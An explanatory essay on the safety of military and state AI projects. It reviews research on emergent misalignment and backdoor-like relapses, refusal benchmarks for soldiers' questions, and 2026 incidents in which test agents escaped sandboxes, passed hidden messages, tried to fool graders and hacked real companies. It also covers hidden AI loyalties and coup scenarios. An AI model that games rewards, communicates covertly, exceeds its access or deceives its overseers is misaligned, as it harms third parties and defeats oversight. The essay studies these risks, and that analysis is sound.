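In the first experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. These were about 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. When the researchers then asked about other subjects, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and called for the eradication of humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated subjects is known as emergent misalignment.

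The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 20% on the eight best-known questions and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. Betley and colleagues chose the eight because the answers they had seen were interesting.

Betley and colleagues also ran two control experiments that bear directly on military training. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a model trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did a model trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The second result suggests that the cause was the implied betrayal of a user who wanted working code, rather than the flawed code itself.

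Researchers at OpenAI then found that many kinds of bad advice have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, while matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a grader rewards some of them, also caused misalignment when the grader rewarded bad answers. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, trained this way, sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

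Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, which they called a "toxic persona", that became stronger in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This suggests that the model first learns to imitate villains from the many in its training text, and that later training on bad examples leads it to act like one of them.

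Later studies show that the effect is real but varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried the insecure code on 12 open-weight models, running each twice. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect both times. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. On their scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible), scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size.

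The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters, and they also found that insecure code had little effect on answers to the eight famous questions. Other data had a larger effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for example, reports that risky financial data raised the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from zero to 40.7%. The benchmark's extreme scores need some caution, because Ministral also lost general ability during fine-tuning, which may account for part of its score, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture.

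Several methods reduce the effect, and some take little work. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Intermediate versions of GPT-4o are not accessible, but training it more slowly removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with almost no loss of skill. Wang and colleagues used only 200 harmless examples to repair a model that had been trained on insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a related internal pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

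Some repairs may be shallower than they look. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and others in which repaired models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a certain cue appeared in the conversation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a repair that seemed almost instant, but the researchers found that the length of the training answers explained most of the effect. Once they corrected for length, the model could go bad and recover repeatedly. They concluded that the phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implied. That is mildly reassuring about the size of the danger, but it makes the danger harder to predict.

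### Would military data have the same effect?

None of these experiments used military training data. Domingues and colleagues collected 41 datasets that other researchers had reported to cause emergent misalignment. The subjects they name range from clinical and legal advice to sports and aesthetic preferences, but do not include war. In their introduction, Schreiber and Goldstein give a hypothetical example of a defence ministry that trains a model to refuse less and ends up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems.

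The existing results are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on a benchmark about harm, deception and the pursuit of power, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of the skill being trained. They think this happened because the training was too close in meaning to the behaviour they measured. Killing and deceiving are even closer to that behaviour, so by this reasoning a model trained to plan strikes or write propaganda aimed at an enemy would be among the worst cases.

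The teaching experiment suggests the opposite. A model that gives an officer an accurate and lawful plan of attack is honestly doing what a legitimate institution asked of it, so training on such examples might not make it malicious. If so, the content of military work would matter less than the way developers present it in training. The danger would come mainly from examples in which the model cheats its own operator, ignores the rules of engagement or exploits flaws in its grading, rather than from examples of lawful military work.

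The second view seems somewhat more likely because it explains why the same flawed code did harm in one setting and none in the other. But propaganda and cyberattacks are hard cases for this view, since the model deceives somebody even when it serves its user faithfully. A fairly simple, direct test would be to train separate copies of one model on lawful military plans, unlawful military plans and civilian planning of similar difficulty, then question all three about unrelated matters.

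### Models that refuse soldiers

Armed forces complain of the opposite problem, that civilian models are too cautious to be useful. EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military models, tried to measure this. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes 221 questions written by US Army veterans, one of whom had served 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans were asked to write realistic, common questions that a model might wrongly classify as unsafe. The company tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions. The table gives some of the results.

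| Model | Answered (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7 | 33.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 |
| GPT 4.1 | 12.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 96.7 |

In the remaining cases the model dodged the question, returned nothing or lacked the information. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2%.

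These figures are weak evidence of how often models refuse soldiers' requests in ordinary work, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that civilian models serve soldiers badly, and it keeps the veterans' questions private. It tested the public versions of the models, whereas the Pentagon uses special versions such as Claude Gov. But the choice of questions can't explain the large gaps between models, because every model was tested on the same ones.

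EdgeRunner 20B is a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b with added military training. The original refused 97.0% of the test questions, and the military version refused 96.7%. Military training evidently need not make a model noticeably more willing to discuss war, so an armed force that wants fewer refusals has to reduce them separately.

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a military model should never refuse a legitimate question. Soldiers use these systems in dangerous situations with little time. They need to understand how terrorists operate in order to defend against them, and military action is violent, so a model that avoids violent subjects can't help with much of their work. A soldier who asks how a roadside bomb works may be trying to get past it alive, in which case a refusal, which a civilian company may regard as the safe option, can get the soldier killed.

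A broader argument for obedience is that it is itself a form of safety. A commander has to know beforehand what each weapon and unit will do, and a system that sometimes declines orders for reasons of its own makes planning harder. It may also fail at the worst moment, when the orders are most violent. On this view, armed forces have more reason than most customers to avoid a system that acts against its operators' intentions.

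This is persuasive for the kind of question the veterans wrote. The refusals in the study don't look like ethical judgment. When the company had other AI models write similar questions, GPT 5.2 answered 15.9% of them, compared with 4.2% of the veterans' questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 56.9%, compared with 46.6%. A safeguard whose strength varies this much across similar questions protects civilians poorly and gets in soldiers' way.

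A model with all its refusals removed would follow unlawful orders as well as lawful ones, so it would also help an officer who was planning a massacre or a coup. Human soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly illegal orders, and it would be odd to call them unpredictable because of it. The better aim would be a model that reliably answers lawful questions and refuses a short list of things its operators have agreed on in advance. Such a model would also be predictable, though nobody has shown that it can be built to the standard a commander would want.

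Wang and colleagues have the best evidence on whether a model without refusals also becomes malicious. They tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful and never to refuse. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but was not misaligned in general. When they fine-tuned it on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one.

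So a lack of refusals does not make a model hostile, contrary to the defence ministry story, but it may remove some protection against later mistakes in training. This matters to an armed force that keeps training its models by reward, for instance in simulated combat, where the scoring may favour unintended tricks.

### Autonomy and access to weapons

Connecting a model to a weapon can make the whole system less safe even though the model itself stays the same, because it changes how much harm an error can do and how long anyone has to correct it.

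Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list examples of the many such systems already in use. The examples come from at least eight countries and include the Russian Lancet, a drone that reportedly finds its own targets and crashes into them. Their main technical worry is brittleness, the often sharp drop in performance when an AI meets conditions unlike those it trained on. A system that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Engineers can make this worse by tuning a weapon to do well on one test range, because it may then do worse in environments it originally trained for but where they haven't tested it. A patrol robot on a tense border might mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire.

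Civilian AI is brittle too. A driverless car can fail in unfamiliar weather, but its maker can collect data from millions of miles of ordinary driving before selling it. An army cannot rehearse a real war, and its enemy will look for whatever confuses the system. Even a very careful army would face both problems.

Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that autonomous weapons could be the safest layer of military AI, and they worry more about systems that plan strategy or warn of attack. A planning system could fail by advising its government that it must strike first or lose for ever. An early-warning system could raise a false alarm, as older systems have done, and people might find the mistake harder to recognise if they couldn't follow the AI's reasoning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues raise a related problem with rules that depend on whether a human is "in the loop", since a system that only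 gives advice can still shape a decision to kill, and some drones switch between requiring human approval and acting autonomously during a mission.

### Can testing make up for this?

Defenders of military AI can reply that weapons, unlike chatbots, must pass tests before use. Under the American military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers are to eliminate hazards where possible, reduce the rest and compare the remaining risk with a defined limit. Most AI companies did not have to meet a comparable standard when they released a chatbot. If armed forces held AI to this standard, military adaptation could make a system safer than the civilian original.

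Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the standard for acceptable risk is weakening where it is needed. They trace the standard to the Cold War and to Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later tried to settle how much risk from nuclear power the public should accept. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and West say AI companies have applied safety engineering terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", to much looser practices and have used competition with China to justify haste. They point out that Starr worked during a nuclear arms race and did not treat it as a reason to weaken the standard.

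A safety engineer also has to know what a system is for, and a general-purpose model has no single use. Engineers can calculate how often a missile's fuse will fail, but they would struggle even to list the ways a language model might fail across all the tasks a headquarters could give it. Khlaaf and West reject the common shortcut of comparing the model with an average human, because AI fails in ways that humans don't and that the people working with it would not expect. They are less convincing when they blame organisations concerned with AI safety for the rush into defence. In the 2026 dispute Anthropic, which is one of those organisations, called its own model too unreliable for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted the restriction removed.

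The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons be tested in realistic conditions and that a system be tested again after it is changed. It also requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. However, the directive does not apply to cyber weapons, such as an AI agent that breaks into foreign networks. It also does not cover a model that only writes plans or ranks targets for a human to approve, unless that model is part of a weapon system.

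Recent policy has also made testing harder. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by about half. The 30-day target in his January 2026 strategy leaves testers little time to check each new model for faults that may appear only in unusual conditions.

More time would not solve the whole problem. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, judge in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that present safety methods cannot guarantee how the most advanced models will behave in military settings. They compare AI with missiles inspected under a Cold War treaty. Two Soviet types looked the same from outside and only one was banned, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. No instrument can yet distinguish a safe model from one that has only passed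 its tests. The repaired models that misbehaved again when given a cue are small examples of the second kind, and a battlefield contains many cues that no tester thought to try.

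## Would a secret state project be run less carefully than a company?

If tests cannot show that an AI system is safe, its makers depend on people who notice mistakes and can act on them. Critics of secret projects argue that secrecy leaves fewer such people. Outsiders cannot check the work. Managers split it into compartments, so safety staff may not know what other teams are building. After an accident, nobody publishes a report that could help other projects. The project also exists to beat a rival whose progress is hard to observe, and people who fear that a rival is ahead set short deadlines.

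Companies also keep secrets and race each other, so these complaints matter only if secret state projects do worse in practice. The best evidence comes from twentieth-century weapons programmes, including one in which everyone's life depended on a calculation being correct.

### What the bomb builders checked

In the summer of 1942 the American physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic bomb would create unprecedented heat on Earth. In theory, the heat might start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Robert Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. The physicists redid the calculations at once and concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. Teller's result had come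 from very cautious assumptions.

The Manhattan Project deserves some credit, because some of the best physicists in the country stopped to check. Ord objects that nobody outside the project reviewed their work, and that they wanted their country to have the bomb. He remarks that a typical academic paper gets more outside review. The project could have done better without telling the public anything, for instance by asking a second group of physicists to work through the problem independently, or by appointing a team to argue against going ahead.

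The answer also stayed secret, so it could not reassure anyone else who faced the same danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never told him for certain whether a nuclear reaction could be controlled. A secret safety finding helps protect only the project that made it, but in this case a mistake by either side could have killed everyone.

Ord doubts that a single nation had the right to decide whether the checking was good enough. Chauncey Starr, the Manhattan Project engineer who later studied acceptable risk, held a similar view. Khlaaf and West report that he thought technologists in a democracy should only estimate a risk, and other people should decide whether to accept it. By that standard, an AI company shouldn't decide for itself whether its model is safe enough to release, either.

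The bomb builders were right about the atmosphere, but a later mistake casts doubt on how reliable their calculation was. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. According to Ord, scientists at Los Alamos expected a yield of 5 megatons and got about three times as much. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute no energy, but it contributed more than the other form. Ord points out that they had spent much longer on this calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and by then knew more about fusion. He thinks the chance of a major error should be below 1% when all humanity is at risk, and Castle Bravo makes it hard to believe that the 1942 check met that standard. Outside reviewers might have missed the problem with lithium-7 too, since the physics was new to everyone.

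Secrecy did affect what people learned afterwards. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that it had moved 28 Americans and 236 islanders during a "routine atomic test" and that all were well. The public learned how bad the fallout was only when a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, reached port with a crew of 23 suffering from radiation sickness.

### Compartments and an unseen rival

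The physicist Richard Feynman later described how secrecy endangered workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They were planning to store enriched uranium in water. The army had not told them that water reduces the amount needed to start a chain reaction, so they could have killed themselves with a burst of radiation. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos happened to notice, and Feynman went to explain the physics. By his account, the officer in charge took a few minutes to agree that the workers had to know. Feynman may have embellished the story, but it plausibly shows how security rules can keep safety knowledge that a project already has from the workers who need it.

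The leaders of a secret project could also fail to pass information on to its scientists. In 1941 British scientists sent the Americans their MAUD report on how to build a uranium bomb. Lyman Briggs, who led the American programme, filed it and did not show it to his scientists for five months, according to Ord. Meanwhile, the Americans were considering a design that would have fizzled. In this case secrecy delayed the project rather than making it less safe, but a report about a hazard could have been withheld in the same way.

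Fear of Germany then led the project to consider a weapon it had not planned. From late 1942 American scientists worried that Germany might already have enough radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies. By the middle of 1943 some of them were working out which isotopes would poison people best and how to spread them. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack. Ord uses this episode to show that ignorance about a rival can speed up dangerous work. He also warns that accurate information might have done the same, because Germany would probably have expanded its own programme if it had known how much the Americans were doing.

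### Two accidents in one week

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a commercial power station in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Five days later anthrax spores escaped from a secret military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The reactor accident itself killed nobody, while the anthrax leak killed at least 66 people.

Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later defected, said that a worker had removed a clogged filter and left a note, but a supervisor failed to record this in the logbook. The next shift started the machinery without the filter. Alibek heard this second-hand, but if it is true, the cause was an ordinary mistake that could also happen in a commercial factory. Secrecy made the accident worse, because nobody told doctors in the city what had escaped, and they at first treated patients for pneumonia. The authorities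 blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons, so an honest account would have revealed that it was violating the treaty.

The official story lasted for 13 years. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and an expert on these weapons, found it plausible in the 1980s. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson's team, which went to the city that year, showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

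After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, by contrast, a presidential commission published its findings within seven months, and the industry set up a body to share lessons between plants. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar fault without serious harm, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Commercial ownership had not made the industry good at learning from faults, and it improved after a public failure embarrassed it.

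The comparison is somewhat unfair to military secrecy, since the Soviet government also hid civilian accidents. But democracies have used military secrecy to hide carelessness too. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and three civilian engineers were among the dead. The engineers' widows sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted that the report could reveal military secrets. When it became public decades later, it contained little about the equipment and a good deal about poor maintenance.

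### Military programmes with good records

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955. By its own count, it has passed 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident, although much of the technology is secret and crews live close to the reactors. Admiral Hyman Rickover led the programme for more than thirty years. His office approved the designs, chose and trained the officers, and stayed responsible for the reactors after the ships sailed. Civilian experts with security clearances reviewed the designs. Rickover's successors serve eight-year terms, which is long for a military post. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the accident board recommended that NASA, a civilian agency, learn from this programme.

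Military discipline alone does not explain that record. The Soviet navy was at least as secretive and strict, but in July 1961 a reactor on its submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight of the crew died within weeks. The Soviet leadership had hurried the boat into service without a backup cooling system to catch up with the Americans. In the same year, an accident at an experimental US Army reactor in Idaho killed three servicemen.

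None of the 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents that the Pentagon has acknowledged for 1950 to 1980 caused a nuclear explosion, but this was partly luck. When a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina in January 1961, one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to arm it. A weapons engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for such mechanisms, later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a disaster.

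The locks on nuclear weapons show how criticism can work inside a secret programme. In late 1960, members of a congressional committee who had security clearances toured bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry to stop a foreign pilot from taking off with one. Engineers at Sandia already had an idea for a lock that needed a code, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for the weapons in Europe. But these locks work only if the people using them cooperate. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied this.

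### What separated the good cases from the bad

The Navy's reactor programme had one office with the power to say no, and everyone knew which it was, whereas the safety of Sverdlovsk depended on a handwritten note, if Alibek was right.

Failures in the reactor programme were also easy to see. A leaking reactor sets off instruments and makes people ill, so a captain cannot easily mistake it for success. Bombs that fell out of aircraft without exploding were also obvious failures, and they frightened engineers into improving the switches. By contrast, anthrax spores are invisible, so a leak can go unnoticed, and nobody would have survived a fire in the atmosphere to learn from it.

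Finally, the Navy had time to learn, and it kept the same basic type of reactor for decades, so lessons from one ship applied to the next.

A state AI project could have the first of these advantages, perhaps more easily than a company, since a government can give an inspector legal powers and a long term of office. It would struggle to have the other two, because a model can pass its tests and still misbehave later, and developers replace their models within months. In these respects building advanced AI is closer to designing the first hydrogen bombs than to running submarine reactors. A company would face the same problems, so the comparison depends partly on how companies deal with failures that are hard to see, of which the leading companies had several in 2026.

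### The companies' accidents

During tests of their hacking ability, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached external systems that they had no permission to enter. The largest incident involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs it from their records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

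OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string of characters. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the program could not be broken into through that flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they shared a store of software packages, and on 8 July one discovered that it could leave messages there in folder names. Others soon joined in.

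Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret strings. But they believed a second check would examine how they had got the answers, so they tried to deceive it. On 10 July an agent found working passwords for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The next day about 700 agents were attacking the platform, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never set up the second check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

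OpenAI had already had a warning. On 26 June agents had gained full control of the software store, and they were leaving each other messages there too. OpenAI investigated after their activity caused an outage on 4 July. It paused a number of tests, replaced the store with a clean copy on 6 July and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents were sending each other messages again by the next afternoon. OpenAI had restarted within days without making sure that the agents could no longer communicate, which is the kind of haste that critics expect of a secret project working to a deadline.

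Anthropic's cases were smaller but went unnoticed for longer. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm providing the test environments, had left a connection open. One model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared its name with an invented one and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In all four runs, it identified the system as real and continued. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third model stopped once it identified its target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed anything.

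Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular. It guessed passwords in one case and used passwords it found online in the others. Google said the model stopped each time it realised the systems were real. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had already disclosed a similar incident involving Irregular.

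### How the public found out

The companies published their accidents, but none of the three whose timing is well documented did so entirely on its own initiative.

| Developer | Break-ins | Developer knew | Public disclosure | What came before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests |
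| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | The *Wall Street Journal* asked about the break-ins |

Anthropic moved quickly once its review began. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations four days later. But it began the review because OpenAI had published, and OpenAI published after its victim had done so, so each company learned from information that another had made public.

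A company under less pressure can withhold details from the public, as Google did. It told the three hacked firms and the federal authorities but would not name the victims or the version of Gemini, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* (2026). Google argued that the public did not need to know because the model had done no harm, and compared the break-ins to a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is poor because companies that run bug bounties invite the hackers. Jack Cable, who heads a security start-up, described the problem better when he said that models were going out of bounds and "doing actual cyberattacks", as quoted in News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

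Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google was by then one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed a lapse. In this commercial baseline, companies disclosed lapses when a victim, a competitor or a journalist gave them reason to, and most of the main facts were public within a few months.

### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood, work in its offices for six days. They used AI tools to help them read about 1,300 unedited transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they found gaps.

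OpenAI still largely set the terms. The two sides agreed on seven questions, but these did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. The researchers could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, though METR says that any important cuts are marked. METR also admits that it knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. A LessWrong commenter on *brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called for investigators to be given, by law if necessary, the kind of access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have.

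Even with perfect access, the incident would have been hard to understand. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to rely on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This model had also taken part in the attack, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had disguised as something else, though all the examples METR found were small. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), none of the 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI, and only a handful considered it. A classified project would face the same difficulties, and fewer people would be free to help.

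### Would a classified project have disclosed them?

A secret military laboratory might have avoided some of these accidents. Anthropic's and Google's models got out because somebody had left an internet connection open, and armed forces have long experience of running computers offline. But a laboratory that wants agents for cyberwarfare will eventually have to let them practise on realistic networks. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

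If a classified agent escaped, the government would probably not disclose it for years. The victim could announce a break-in, as Hugging Face did, but might never learn who was responsible. Officials would have more reason to stay silent than Google had, because disclosure would reveal a secret programme and, if the victim were foreign, might mean admitting to what looked like an attack. Google also had to deal with federal authorities, who would themselves be in charge of a state project.

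Keeping accidents secret would also hurt other developers and outside researchers. Anthropic found its own break-ins because it had read about OpenAI's, and it might otherwise have continued the same tests with the same open connection. Rendall and colleagues, who work outside the industry, cite the published reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards. Neither use would be possible if only a few dozen people with security clearances could read an accident report.

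Government bodies do sometimes publish reports on their own incidents. Rendall and colleagues cite one by the UK's AI Security Institute about an incident in July. But publishing fits the institute's purpose, which is to test models and warn people about them. An office developing a secret weapon would be more likely to follow the Pentagon, which took until the early 1980s to publish its list of nuclear accidents going back to 1950.

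Outsiders with security clearances could make up for part of this. Rickover's programme had civilian reviewers, and a congressional committee exposed the poor control of bombs in Europe. A government could give an inspectorate access to every transcript, bar the project from choosing the questions, and require the inspectorate to pass technical warnings to companies without revealing their source. Such an inspectorate could see more than METR saw at OpenAI. But a government might not create one, particularly if it believed that a rival was close.

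### The case for state control

The strongest reason to put advanced AI under state control is to prevent theft. A state can vet staff, guard buildings and use its intelligence services to find spies better than any company can. The 2026 incidents suggest that companies need this help. OpenAI reported that by 19 July its own agents had obtained administrator rights and passwords in part of its infrastructure. Skilled foreign spies would presumably have found weaknesses there too.

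The Manhattan Project shows the limits of this argument. Soviet spies worked inside Los Alamos, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme noted that his latest batch of stolen documents came to about 3,000 pages. Ord says many spies acted from conviction and some were disgusted by offers of money, so high pay would not have stopped them. He estimates that key ideas about AI would leak within two months to two years even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. He concludes that nobody should plan to build powerful AI first and then work on safety during the lead they expect to have.

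It helps the case for a state project that a stolen AI model is a finished product, which needs only computers to run. When Fuchs passed on a description of the bomb, the Soviet Union still had to build the factories. The model file is therefore worth guarding even if the ideas behind it leak. As a compromise, the state could protect the files and the computers while outside researchers remain free to study and criticise the methods.

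A state also has the legal authority to halt work by every developer in its territory at once. A company can stop its own tests, as Anthropic did in July, and several longer pauses followed the incidents, but it cannot make its competitors stop. The state's authority could be decisive if one developer found a serious danger that the others wanted to ignore. However, a government running its own project would have to use this power against itself. The Navy dealt with a smaller version of this problem by giving the reactor office authority over ships that other officers wanted at sea.

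Finally, a state project has no shareholders and no product to launch, so it could have kept the OpenAI agents switched off for a month in July without losing customers. But governments have their own deadlines. The Manhattan Project's managers wanted a bomb before the war ended, and many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German one. By the end of 1944 American investigators had good evidence that Germany was far from building one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for that reason.

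## Would a military project put too much power in too few hands?

Joseph Rotblat's departure did not stop the atomic bomb, because almost everyone else stayed. When enough people refuse, however, they can bring down a government. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor of Germany. Most army commanders would not fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected government fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and workers went on strike, so he gave up on the fifth day.

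*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which a state's dependence on soldiers and police restrains it. They can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow a government, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to the people they come from. AI that took over their work would weaken both restraints, and automated surveillance could let the state break up protests before they grew.

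Soldiers do not always use this freedom to protect democracy. In September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that his coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44% six months earlier. An army of machines that acted only on lawful orders would not have carried out the coup. AI could therefore make it harder for generals to depose an elected leader. But it could also make it easier for an elected leader to stay in power illegally, because such a leader already has the right to give orders and lacks only people willing to carry out the illegal ones.

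A military project raises concern about concentrated power because it connects AI to a chain of command and to weapons. A company that replaced all its staff with AI would have a very capable workforce but no army.

Today's AI cannot replace an army either. People still fuel, arm and repair drones, and any of them can refuse. But The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that the Pentagon asked to increase its autonomous warfare group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year.

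### Three routes to a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, made the fullest study of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene, so a plotter would not need to automate a whole army. They describe three ways AI could make a coup easier.

One risk is that a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly built to follow his orders, perhaps arguing that a rival country was doing the same. This would depend heavily on the state, because a company cannot arm its AI systems and give them legal authority over citizens.

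A system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve everyone while secretly working for one person. The head of an AI company could have his AI researchers build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. Armed forces that bought these commercial models could then acquire the loyalty even though it began outside the military. In an early test, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question the finished models usually missed such loyalties, while checks on the training data reliably found the examples that had caused them. A military buyer that tests only the finished product could therefore miss one too.

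The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people can use the most capable systems before anyone else has anything comparable. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a small group of trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their next model and gradually use it for their own purposes. The leaders of a secret state project could do the same. They would start with closer links to the armed forces, whereas the executive would need some way to turn plans into physical power.

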